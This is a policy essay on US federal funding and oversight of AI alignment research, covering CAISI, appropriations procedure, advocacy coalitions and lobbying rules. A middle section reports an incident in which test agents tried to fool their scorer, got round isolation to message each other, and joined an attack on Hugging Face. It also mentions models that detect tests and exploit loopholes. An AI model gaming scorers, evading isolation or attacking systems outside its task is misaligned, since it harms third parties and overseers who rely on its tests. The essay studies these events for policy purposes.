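In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A government that makes such decisions needs people who can check whether a model is as dangerous or as safe as its developer claims.

CAISI employs such people, but they seem to have had little influence on this decision. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center apparently tested the model days before it went offline, while the President's advisers and several business leaders fought over what to do. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. The article says a larger budget would probably not be enough, which is notable because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports alignment research.

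The British AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and a much larger budget. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, counting the $10 million from Congress and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. Transformer also found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none that CAISI did. CAISI may have reported problems privately, so the comparison does not prove that it found fewer.

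The Defense Department needs similar expertise to decide which AI systems to use. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to obey), recommends in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) that the military add such tests to its normal testing process. Officials would set an acceptable failure rate in advance and compare the results with it. Apollo also warns that an enemy could use misalignment as sabotage by corrupting a model's training data so that the model departs from a commander's intentions.

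Suppose the department would accept one failure in 1,000 uses. If a model does not fail in n independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so they would need roughly 3,000 trials without a failure. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognize a test and to exploit loopholes in it. More trials would not fix that, so the department would need a way to find out whether a model changes its behavior when it detects a test, which is an alignment research problem.

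### Competition with China

Members of Congress often discuss AI as a contest with China. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill on CAISI, told a hearing in January 2026 that American leadership in AI was essential to growth and national security, and named the Chinese Communist Party as a competitor (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that good standards from NIST and CAISI would "empower the proliferation of this technology across many industries" (MeriTalk).

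Alignment research fits this argument because hospitals and armies have to limit their use of a system if they cannot predict how it will fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations made a similar case in an April letter to House appropriators, asking for more money for NIST's AI work, including interpretability, to maintain the country's "edge" and build public trust. The signatories include universities and AI companies that could benefit from the money. The premise is plausible, but the letter does not estimate how much faster Americans would adopt AI if NIST had a larger budget.

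The competition argument can also conflict with the argument for independence. If an American professor publishes a method for controlling AI agents, Chinese developers can use it too. Americans benefit if the method keeps a Chinese company's agents from attacking American computers, but it is less welcome if it makes Chinese weapons more reliable. An official who funds the research mainly to beat China therefore has a reason to keep the results secret.

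Such an official may also favor research that helps the military deploy a system over research that might show the system is not ready. The Pentagon's AI strategy emphasizes speed, which makes that preference more likely.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts models and data for AI researchers to share. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced the models' safeguards and tried to seal off the test environment from the internet. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents working on them began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

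METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. METR is a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. Two of its staff investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

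Experts disagreed about how much to blame the AI. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools argued that people had switched off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, described the attack as almost entirely self-directed. A month later, METR reported that agents had joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks, which counts against Cools's claim that the system followed its instructions. But he is right that people made the choices that allowed the attack. Better isolation might have stopped it without any progress in alignment, so the incident supports spending on security at least as strongly as spending on alignment research.

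OpenAI had not intended to release the main model involved, and an unnamed source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* described one of the unreleased models as misaligned and lacking some of the usual training. Ordinary products may therefore not behave the same way. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in METR's largest set, or about 10 percent.

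### What the investigators could see

OpenAI investigated the incident itself and worked with Hugging Face. METR and Redwood provided an outside assessment on terms they had agreed with OpenAI.

| | What METR and Redwood had | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits | The original plan was for two days |
| Questions | Seven, one of which OpenAI requested | Excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response |
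| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the main message board | OpenAI supplied the data, and a small part of the activity was missing |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, with about $400,000 of free credits | No use of the main model in the attack |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the scope and terms of the work | OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information |

METR praised OpenAI's cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the main model either, because the company had deactivated it. METR also wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

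METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR says this affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR had taken no payment from OpenAI, so even an assessor with independent funding can be cautious if it needs the company's permission to return.

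The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators analyzed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the models under investigation. METR found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

The agreed scope left out the important question of when OpenAI learned that its agents were misbehaving. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until after someone had notified the FBI. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, accused the company of knowing about rogue behavior and letting the tests continue. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had seen earlier misbehavior but missed the attack. OpenAI researchers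 told METR that the models had been improvising unauthorized message boards since at least May.

Hawley opened his own investigation on 9 September. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that he asked why the outside investigators had limited access to some records and models. He also asked for OpenAI's agreements with them. His letter contained 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. A Senate subcommittee can seek documents that METR had no power to demand, but it needs technical staff to interpret them, and a stronger CAISI could help with that.

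### What public researchers could add

METR said it would have liked the investigation to also examine whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training.

University researchers could study the last of these on models that anyone can download. They might give agents a mixture of possible and impossible tasks, vary what the agents know about the scoring, and measure how often they cheat. They could then change the training and repeat the experiment. Other groups could check the results, and OpenAI would have no right to redact them, although they would not show exactly what happened inside OpenAI.

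Scale would be an obstacle for universities. METR used $400,000 of credits for analysis alone, which equals about 40 percent of an average grant from NSF's first round of AI safety awards. A university could more easily study ten cooperating agents than 1,200, but the smaller group might behave differently.

CAISI is better placed to look for a broader pattern because it could compare confidential records from several companies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, would prefer more of that information to be public. After the breach, he said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He later asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense and release details of the attack for others to study, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls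 for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in openness, but his argument for sharing evidence does not depend on it.

After the breach, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with proprietary models, but their safety guardrails blocked its requests. It turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Hugging Face might not have needed a Chinese model if American models had been better at distinguishing a defender from an attacker. Research on that problem is misuse prevention rather than alignment, but it is safety work that would also make American products more useful.

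### The argument in Congress

The day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident, Obernolte cited it to argue for CAISI funding at the July hearing where Kratsios backed more resources for the center. Obernolte called the incident a "loss of control" that "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop, and said the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

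The breach gave Obernolte a better example, but he had already proposed the same $100 million in June. He did not explain what CAISI would have done differently with the money. CAISI could not have stopped the test inside OpenAI, because it had no authority to supervise it. It might have developed better methods for isolating agents, or supplied investigators who did not need the company's credits.

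Transformer's sources attribute the bill's $20 million figure to a House rule that bars new bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. If they are right, the sponsors would need the ceiling raised or waived to authorize more, however strong their example.

Most of the other proposals that followed would regulate developers. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, the bill on oversight of advanced AI. Two other House members introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, comes closer to research. It would ask NIST to develop ways of discovering and controlling AI agents, according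 to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Unless Congress added money, that work would compete with NIST's existing AI projects for funding.

Public opinion on regulation is a poor guide to support for research funding. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which most Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A person could hold that view and still oppose spending more tax money on alignment, or could want more research but no new rules. Advocates need a poll on research spending, preferably with the cost stated in the question.

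### Political direction

Research funded by the government instead of a company can come under the President's influence. Critics cite the removal of "safety" from CAISI's name in June 2025 as an example. Officials said the new name reflected a focus on innovation and standards. The center's new mission included evaluating foreign AI systems and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

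The name change is weaker evidence of interference than it looks. Obernolte has said that many of the center's functions stayed the same. Transformer's sources report that the center kept testing advanced models and doing research, and that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, was still its head of AI safety.

Later events are more worrying. According to Transformer, in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as the center's director, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Independent funding is meant to keep sponsors from blocking publication, but in this case the sponsor was the government.

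Congress could help protect CAISI's independence by requiring it to publish its methods and results, with exceptions for real security risks, and by limiting the reasons for removing its director. A larger budget would not provide this protection, and making the center permanent in law would not by itself establish either safeguard. Supporters can also spread the money among several agencies, so that a researcher dropped by one can apply to another. NSF relies on outside reviewers, which makes it harder for officials to steer individual grants, though its terminations in 2025 show that officials can still cancel them.

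### Speed, access and dependence on companies

AI models will change before a new grant program pays its first researcher, but the problems often last longer. In 2016 a program circled a lagoon to collect points, and in 2026 agents tried to fool their scorer. Both pursued a score instead of what their developers wanted. Grants suit research on lasting problems like this one. Testing a new model next month requires government staff who are already in place, and funding can provide them if people are willing to work for federal salaries.

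Federal funding cannot easily buy researchers access to AI companies' most capable models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a study in early 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. But the study was a voluntary pilot, and a company that disliked the result could decline the next one. Public researchers can do a lot with open models, though these may not behave the same way as the most advanced systems.

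More funding would pay for computing power and staff but would not create a right to inspect a private model. Congress would have to create that right, for instance by requiring outside audits, as the FRONTIER Act would for some developers. An agency could also refuse to buy a company's AI unless the company gives independent researchers access.

Officials may come to depend on the companies they assess, much as METR did. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, and some of its best recruits come from AI companies and may want to return. Its parent department exists to promote economic growth, and finding that a profitable model is unsafe can conflict with that goal. Transformer reports that the House bill on CAISI would require a study of moving the center out of NIST, and that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department. The Defense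 Department is a major customer for AI, so moving CAISI there could replace one conflict of interest with another.

Money can solve part of this problem. METR's $400,000 in free credits would have cost 4 percent of CAISI's $10 million appropriation, so the center could have paid for the same analysis. Permanent staff would also reduce its reliance on people who expect to return to industry. A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would expand federal authority to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. But CAISI, like METR, would still have needed OpenAI's permission to use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal cyber restrictions.

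### Officials who reject catastrophic risk

In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Warnings about human extinction are unlikely to persuade officials who share Trump's view. An administration that considers alignment research pointless can leave it out of its budget request or spend the money on something else.

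Advocates can reply that the arguments from independence, expertise and reliability do not depend on predictions of catastrophe. A general who dismisses the possibility of an AI takeover still wants weapons that follow orders. Trump's own AI Action Plan calls for research on interpretability and control.

If officials fund alignment research only to make today's products reliable, they may neglect problems that would appear only in much more capable systems. Competition between proposals would then favor quick improvements, which companies already have good reasons to pay for.

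Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under that uncertainty, funding research is easier to defend than most regulation because research produces evidence and Congress can stop paying for it. A skeptic who expects a test for deception to find nothing and a researcher who expects it to find a great deal can both vote to spend $10 million on it.

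## How advocates ask Congress for research money

Before Congress can vote on $10 million for a deception test, a member has to ask the appropriators for the money. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Guidance Overview* describes the two kinds of request that matter most here. A programmatic request is for funding a program at a specified level, and a language request is for text in the bill or its report directing an agency to do something. Outside groups cannot file either kind, so they try to give a member's office a request it can file with little extra work, then spend most of a year making sure nobody removes it.

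### Choosing an account and a sponsor

An advocate first has to choose an agency to do the work, because that determines the account, the subcommittee and the deadline. NSF grants and CAISI staff are funded through the CJS bill, a DARPA program is funded through the Defense bill, and computing time at a national laboratory is funded through the Energy and Water bill.

| Bill | House deadline for FY2027 requests | Senate deadline for FY2027 requests |
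|---|---|---|
| Commerce, Justice, Science | 13 March 2026 | 14 April 2026 |
| Energy and Water | 20 March 2026 | 16 April 2026 |
| Defense | 20 March 2026 | 12 May 2026 |

Outside groups have to submit their requests before these member deadlines, because each office needs time to choose among them. The office of Rep. DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, closed its online form on 9 March. Steptoe noted that some House offices set deadlines in the same week that the committee published its guidance, and that some Senate offices closed their forms before the Senate committee had published any. A group that waits for the guidance before writing its request may therefore miss the deadline of the member it wanted.

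Any member can file a request, but a member of the subcommittee that writes the bill is more useful, because she votes on it and deals with the chair all year. For example, Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, sits on the House CJS subcommittee. Her office's *Appropriations Request* page invites funding and language requests from individuals as well as organizations. A professor from her district would have a good reason to ask for a meeting.

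Advocates usually meet with an aide who covers many other subjects. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy until it closed in 2025, estimated that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Explaining how language models work could take all of that time, so advocates do better to bring one page with the amount requested, the budget account, the proposed text and a reason the member's voters would care.

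If the office agrees, its staff upload a signed letter and enter the request in a database accessible only from the House's internal network. The House Appropriations Committee's *Guidance for Programmatic and Language Requests* requires every cosponsor to enter the same request separately. A letter signed by ten members therefore counts as ten requests only if all ten offices enter it, and advocates spend a lot of March reminding them to do so.

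Members also have to rank all their requests to a subcommittee, including the local projects they sponsor, and each House member could propose up to 20 of those projects for FY2027. If a member ranks an alignment program below new radios for a sheriff, the subcommittee's staff can see that the program is a low priority for her. Members may also name their top ten program or language requests across all twelve bills. A place in the top ten of a member the chair wants to please probably helps a program more than several cosponsors who rank it last.

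### A sample request

The House committee's model for a program request is a single sentence with a sum, an account and a program. An alignment request could follow it, with a language request alongside:

For example, an advocate could submit a program request for $20 million in the National Science Foundation's Research and Related Activities account for competitive grants on AI alignment and interpretability. The advocate could also submit a language request asking the Appropriations Committee to direct NSF to award at least $20 million of the money provided for that account in competitive grants for research on the interpretability and control of advanced AI systems, including methods for detecting when a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The requested language could also require NSF to brief the Committee on its plans for these awards within 180 days of the Act's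 enactment.

An aide will ask why the request is for $20 million. NSF planned to spend that much on its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, so the agency has handled a program of this size before. The money would pay for about 20 grants of the size NSF made under that program, and it is less than 0.3 percent of the agency's research account.

"Within the amount provided" means that the committee does not have to increase the account. This makes the request easier to grant, but the money comes from other fields of science, whose advocates may object. Advocates could instead ask for $20 million on top of the account, which the chair would have to take from another agency in the bill.

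Advocates include the word "competitive" because of House rules. The committee warns that a request may be an earmark if it names an outside organization without requiring a competition, or defines a competition so narrowly that only one organization could win it. For example, a request for grants to "a center for human-compatible AI at a public university in northern California" would be too narrow.

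The President's AI Action Plan uses the terms "interpretability and control," so a Republican office can describe the request as carrying out his policy. The longer phrase about unintended goals defines alignment without using the word. If an office cut that phrase, NSF could meet the requirement with grants for more reliable image recognition.

The briefing gives the committee's staff a date to ask what happened. It covers plans because NSF could not make awards within 180 days.

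Committee staff may offer weaker text, such as "encourages" instead of "directs" or "up to" instead of "not less than". The sponsor's office will want to know in advance which changes the advocate can accept. A firm $10 million would be better than "up to $20 million", which sets no minimum.

Appropriators often include paragraphs in committee reports that direct money to specific research. In its FY2027 report, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) gives NIST $25 million for forensic science research, including $2 million for studies of technical merit. It also gives NIST up to $7.56 million for research on wildfires at the edges of towns. An advocate who wanted a larger CAISI could ask for a similar paragraph in the same part of the report.

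### From the first draft to the last negotiation

The House Appropriations Committee published its FY2027 Commerce, Justice, Science bill on 29 April 2026 and scheduled the subcommittee's markup for 8 a.m. the next day (*Committee Releases FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, 2026). Outsiders had less than a day to read the bill, and an advocate whose request was missing could do little in that time. The useful conversations with the chair's staff therefore had to happen between mid-March and late April.

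All eight Republicans present voted for the bill and all six Democrats voted against it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Clears NASA Bill on Party-Line Vote*. Grace Meng, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected to the cuts to NSF and NIST. Her objection did not change the bill, but it gives advocates a reason to approach her in the new Congress, when her party will have the majority.

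Members of the public can also submit written testimony. The House Appropriations Committee's *Instructions for Providing Written Public Witness Testimony* limit it to four pages, beyond which the committee will cut it off, and require a signed disclosure form. For FY2027 it was due on 8 May, eight days after the subcommittee approved its draft, so testimony sent at the deadline could not have influenced that draft. It still puts an argument on the public record, where a member's aide can find it later, and takes little beyond the time needed to write.

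The full committee met on 13 May, and its package of agreed changes was the best remaining chance to add something to the bill. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that the package included an instruction to give the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned space telescope, no less than the $150 million it received in FY2026. Supporters of an alignment program could seek the same kind of change, which protects one project without changing the bill's total.

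An advocate then has to wait for the Senate, sometimes for a long time. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) reported to social scientists in May that the Senate committee hoped to start considering its bills in June. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its CJS text in November. A scientific society with permanent staff in Washington can keep track of the bill during such a delay, but a professor who visited once in March probably won't.

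The final negotiations are private, and an advocate's best hope is that the sponsor will call the negotiators. Once they release the text, changing it is nearly impossible. Support for the FY2026 CJS bill was too broad for members to reopen a dispute over one paragraph. The bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill*.

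### Four senators and $10 million

The campaign for federal AI testing money began with a request that skipped most of these steps. The US AI Safety Institute did not exist when FY2024 requests were due in spring 2023, but Congress was late in finishing that year's spending bills. On 5 January 2024, while the bills were still pending, four senators wrote directly to Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, the leaders of the Senate CJS subcommittee, asking for $10 million to establish the institute.

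Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell wrote the letter (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2024). Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST. The senators wrote that the institute would help the United States keep its lead in AI and work with the 28 countries that had just endorsed a declaration on AI safety in Britain. They also explained how they understood NIST would spend the money, which suggests that their staff had asked the agency. NIST would hire experts in testing models for dangerous abilities and for ways around their safeguards, support a consortium of outside organizations, and start a joint research center on evaluation and safety, which was the part closest to alignment research.

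Two months later, the final FY2024 agreement provided up to $10 million. In *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the Senate Commerce Committee welcomed the "$10 million in initial funding" and recalled the senators' letter. In *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*, Senate Democrats instead credited Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, who had called for balancing innovation with safety. Schumer and the letter may both have helped, since he had influence over every spending agreement that year and the letter gave negotiators a specific sum with support from both parties. The administration also wanted the institute, which might have received some money without either.

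### The coalition letters

In 2024, outside organizations wrote letters supporting a bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law. One coalition, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, called the institute's mission "an urgent priority that deserves our full support". The same phrase appeared in a 2025 letter about funding.

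Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), or ARI, led a letter dated 15 May 2025 that asked Senate appropriators for $47.7 million more for AI research, standards and testing at NIST in FY2026. The 24 signers included Anthropic, Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the main scientific society for AI researchers, and groups that work on privacy and fair housing. Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer group, posted the version for House appropriators, which mistakenly addressed them as leaders of the Senate committee.

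The letter described the $47.7 million as NIST's request, but the figure came from the Biden administration's FY2025 budget of March 2024. The letter disclosed in a footnote that the Trump administration had not yet published a detailed budget for NIST. An appropriator who wanted to follow the new President therefore had no reason to treat the figure as the agency's view. The letter also supported the "AI Safety Institute," which the administration renamed a few weeks later.

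In its letter of 21 April 2026, ARI based its case on competitiveness and the AI Action Plan instead. It mentioned interpretability, which was absent from the 2025 letter, but did not say how much more money NIST should get.

| | January 2024 | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget year | FY2024 | FY2026 | FY2027 |
| Signers | Four senators | 24 organizations | 26 organizations |
| Request | $10 million for the institute | $47.7 million more for AI at NIST | More than the FY2026 level, with no sum |
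| Main arguments | American leadership, work with allies, shared democratic values | Preventing misuse, past cuts to NIST, buildings in disrepair | Staying ahead of other countries, public trust, the AI Action Plan |
| Outcome | Up to $10 million | At least $55 million for AI at NIST, including up to $10 million for CAISI | No final bill as of 3 December 2026; the House bill would cut NIST's research account by 20 percent, or 14 percent without members' local projects |

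The 2026 letter did not name a sum, so on its own it gave appropriators no figure to enter in a funding table. Members also needed a figure, because they cannot file a program request without specifying a funding level. The letter was also late, coming 39 days after members' CJS requests were due and eight days before the House published its bill. ARI and its partners may have given individual offices a figure before the deadline, in which case the letter publicly supported requests already in the database.

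Only 11 organizations signed both letters. Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute and the Federation of American Scientists signed in 2025 but not in 2026. New signers included the software company Workday, a large software trade association and Third Way, a center-left think tank. The 2026 signers appear to lean more toward business and less toward civil rights, which suits that letter's arguments. Anthropic's absence may have been deliberate, since the administration was openly hostile to the company by April 2026, but neither letter lists who declined to sign.

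Some signers had something to gain besides grants. Trustible, for example, sells software that helps companies manage AI risks and follow standards such as NIST's. Such an interest does not make their case wrong, and appropriators expect one from nearly everyone who writes to them. Signers without one, like Public Knowledge, probably made the letters more persuasive.

The coalition does not seem to have won any of the additional $47.7 million for FY2026, since the $55 million minimum for AI was about what NIST had reported spending on AI the year before. In January 2026, MacKenzie announced for ARI in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that NIST's total had risen to $1.85 billion, one paragraph after mentioning the coalition letter. He did not claim that the letter caused the increase, most of which was for members' local projects.

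A level budget was still a decent result in a year when the administration wanted to cut NIST by $325 million. But appropriators also rejected deep cuts at NASA and NSF, which the letter did not discuss, so it is hard to credit the letter for the NIST result. Some of the letter's signers were following the whole bill. In FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*, Gil Ruiz of the Federation of American Scientists praised both the funding levels and the "guardrails" on how agencies could use the money.

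ARI had also sought money for the National AI Research Resource, and the FY2026 law provided $30 million for it. That money might help interpretability researchers more than anything in NIST's budget.

### The groups and their lobbying budgets

ARI works on many AI questions, including chip exports. The AI Policy Network, which signed the 2026 letter, focuses on preparing the government for artificial general intelligence. The Center for AI Policy, which signed the 2025 letter, worked only on catastrophic risk.

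Organizations that employ lobbyists have to report their spending to Congress every quarter. According to Legis1, which summarizes those reports, the AI Policy Network first registered in 2025 and spent $349,000 in the first nine months of that year. It spent $264,000 of this on its own staff and $85,000 on Skyline Capitol, an outside firm that approached the committees on intelligence and surveillance. The Center for AI Policy had three lobbyists, one with more than 16 years' experience in the House, and used no outside firm. It reported spending $531,720 from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2025 (Legis1).

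Those sums cover everything the two groups lobbied on, and research money was at most a small part of it. The AI Policy Network's listed topics include testing rules, liability and keeping dangerous models from spreading. Legis1 also lists $90,000 in lobbying spending by Anthropic for the third quarter of 2025, but this may be a single filing rather than the company's whole lobbying budget.

Scientific societies ask for research money more regularly than AI safety groups do because their members depend on it. COSSA analyzes each CJS bill agency by agency and tells its members what has changed. These societies usually defend NSF's total budget, which helps alignment researchers only indirectly. If that budget were shrinking, a sentence reserving $20 million for alignment could divide the societies from the AI safety groups, since it would leave less money for other research.

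The newest possible ally in Congress is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on 19 November 2026. A caucus is a voluntary group of members that cannot approve bills or spend money. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports seven Republicans among the 26 founding members. Including the three co-chairs, eight of the 29 are Republicans. The members include Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft that became the CAISI bill, and Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the science committee.

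*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists five aims for the caucus, including supporting AI safety bills, arranging briefings after serious incidents and connecting offices with outside experts. Research funding is not among them, but the caucus is still a convenient place to look for cosponsors because its 29 offices already care about the subject. Two of its Republicans, Ben Cline and Celeste Maloy, also sit on the Appropriations Committee. The first test of the caucus's usefulness for funding will come in early 2027, when members start filing requests for FY2028.

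Other offices may also be easier to interest now. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That probably reflects worry about jobs, electricity bills and many other issues besides alignment, but it gives aides a reason to meet with advocates.

### What charities may spend on lobbying

Many organizations in this field are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. In return, lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of the charities' activities. The law does not define "substantial", but most charities can instead choose a fixed limit based on their yearly spending.

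Under that option, a charity may spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. A charity can use no more than a quarter of its limit to urge the public to contact Congress. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a tax on the excess, and one that keeps doing so can lose its tax-exempt status.

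Asking a member of Congress to support $20 million for alignment counts as lobbying, because a spending bill is legislation. Publishing a fair analysis of what federal agencies spend on alignment usually does not, even if the analysis reaches a firm conclusion. A charity may also answer a committee's written request for technical advice without the answer counting toward its lobbying limit, but a general call for public testimony probably doesn't qualify as such a request. University professors also cannot charge time spent lobbying to a federal grant.

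Groups organized under section 501(c)(4) can lobby as much as they like, but their donors get no deduction. Some charities set up a separate 501(c)(4) group, as the Center for AI Safety did with its Action Fund, which signed the 2026 letter. Private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, and many donor-advised funds, which manage charitable gifts for individuals, will not give to 501(c)(4) groups at all. Large AI safety donors can therefore fund alignment research much more easily than they can fund lobbying for it.

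### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

In the about two years before it ran out of money in 2025, the Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. It also brought researchers to Congress to demonstrate AI risks. Its main goal was a licensing system for advanced AI rather than research funding.

Former staff have given several reasons for the closure. The center hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Donors also worried that clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue, or make aides less willing to listen to better advocates later. One former employee at first thought donors were biased against advocacy, but came to think the center's own mistakes mattered more than he had believed.

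He still argued that donors give too little to advocacy. By his count, less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to it, and AI governance groups employ at least three researchers for every advocate. More than ten fellowships train people for research, but he knew of none that trained them to lobby for AI safety. In his view, good proposals reach Congress only if someone turns them into text a congressional office can use and keeps following up.

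The argument comes from people whose employer had just lost its funding, and the center's record is not enough to show whether they are right. Former staff said that three offices accepted their edits to draft bills, but also that they did not really know what impact the center had. Still, the point about usable text is a good one for research funding. The 26 signers of the 2026 coalition letter did not use their expertise to propose a sum or draft a paragraph. One more person who knew the March deadline might have helped the letter more than another ten signatures.

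The worry about using up aides' patience is harder to judge. If two groups ask the same aide for different alignment programs, she could easily end up pursuing neither. Their requests would reinforce each other if they asked for the same program, which is the main reason to coordinate the text before anyone files it.

### The dispute over paid fellows

AI safety donors have also influenced Washington by paying for people who work in congressional offices. In 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows placed by the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. More than a dozen AI fellows were then working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner later reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed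 fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He saw a conflict of interest when Open Philanthropy's fellows helped write AI laws, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on catastrophe would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing, and that licensing would protect the largest companies.

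Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, or assign fellows to particular offices. He pointed out that other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that each fellow's work is "entirely driven by their host organization". The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which suggests the program is not partisan but does not address the complaint about catastrophic risk.

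Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also wrote in it that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Applicants could reasonably have concluded that an interest in catastrophic risk would help them, even if nobody rejected those without it.

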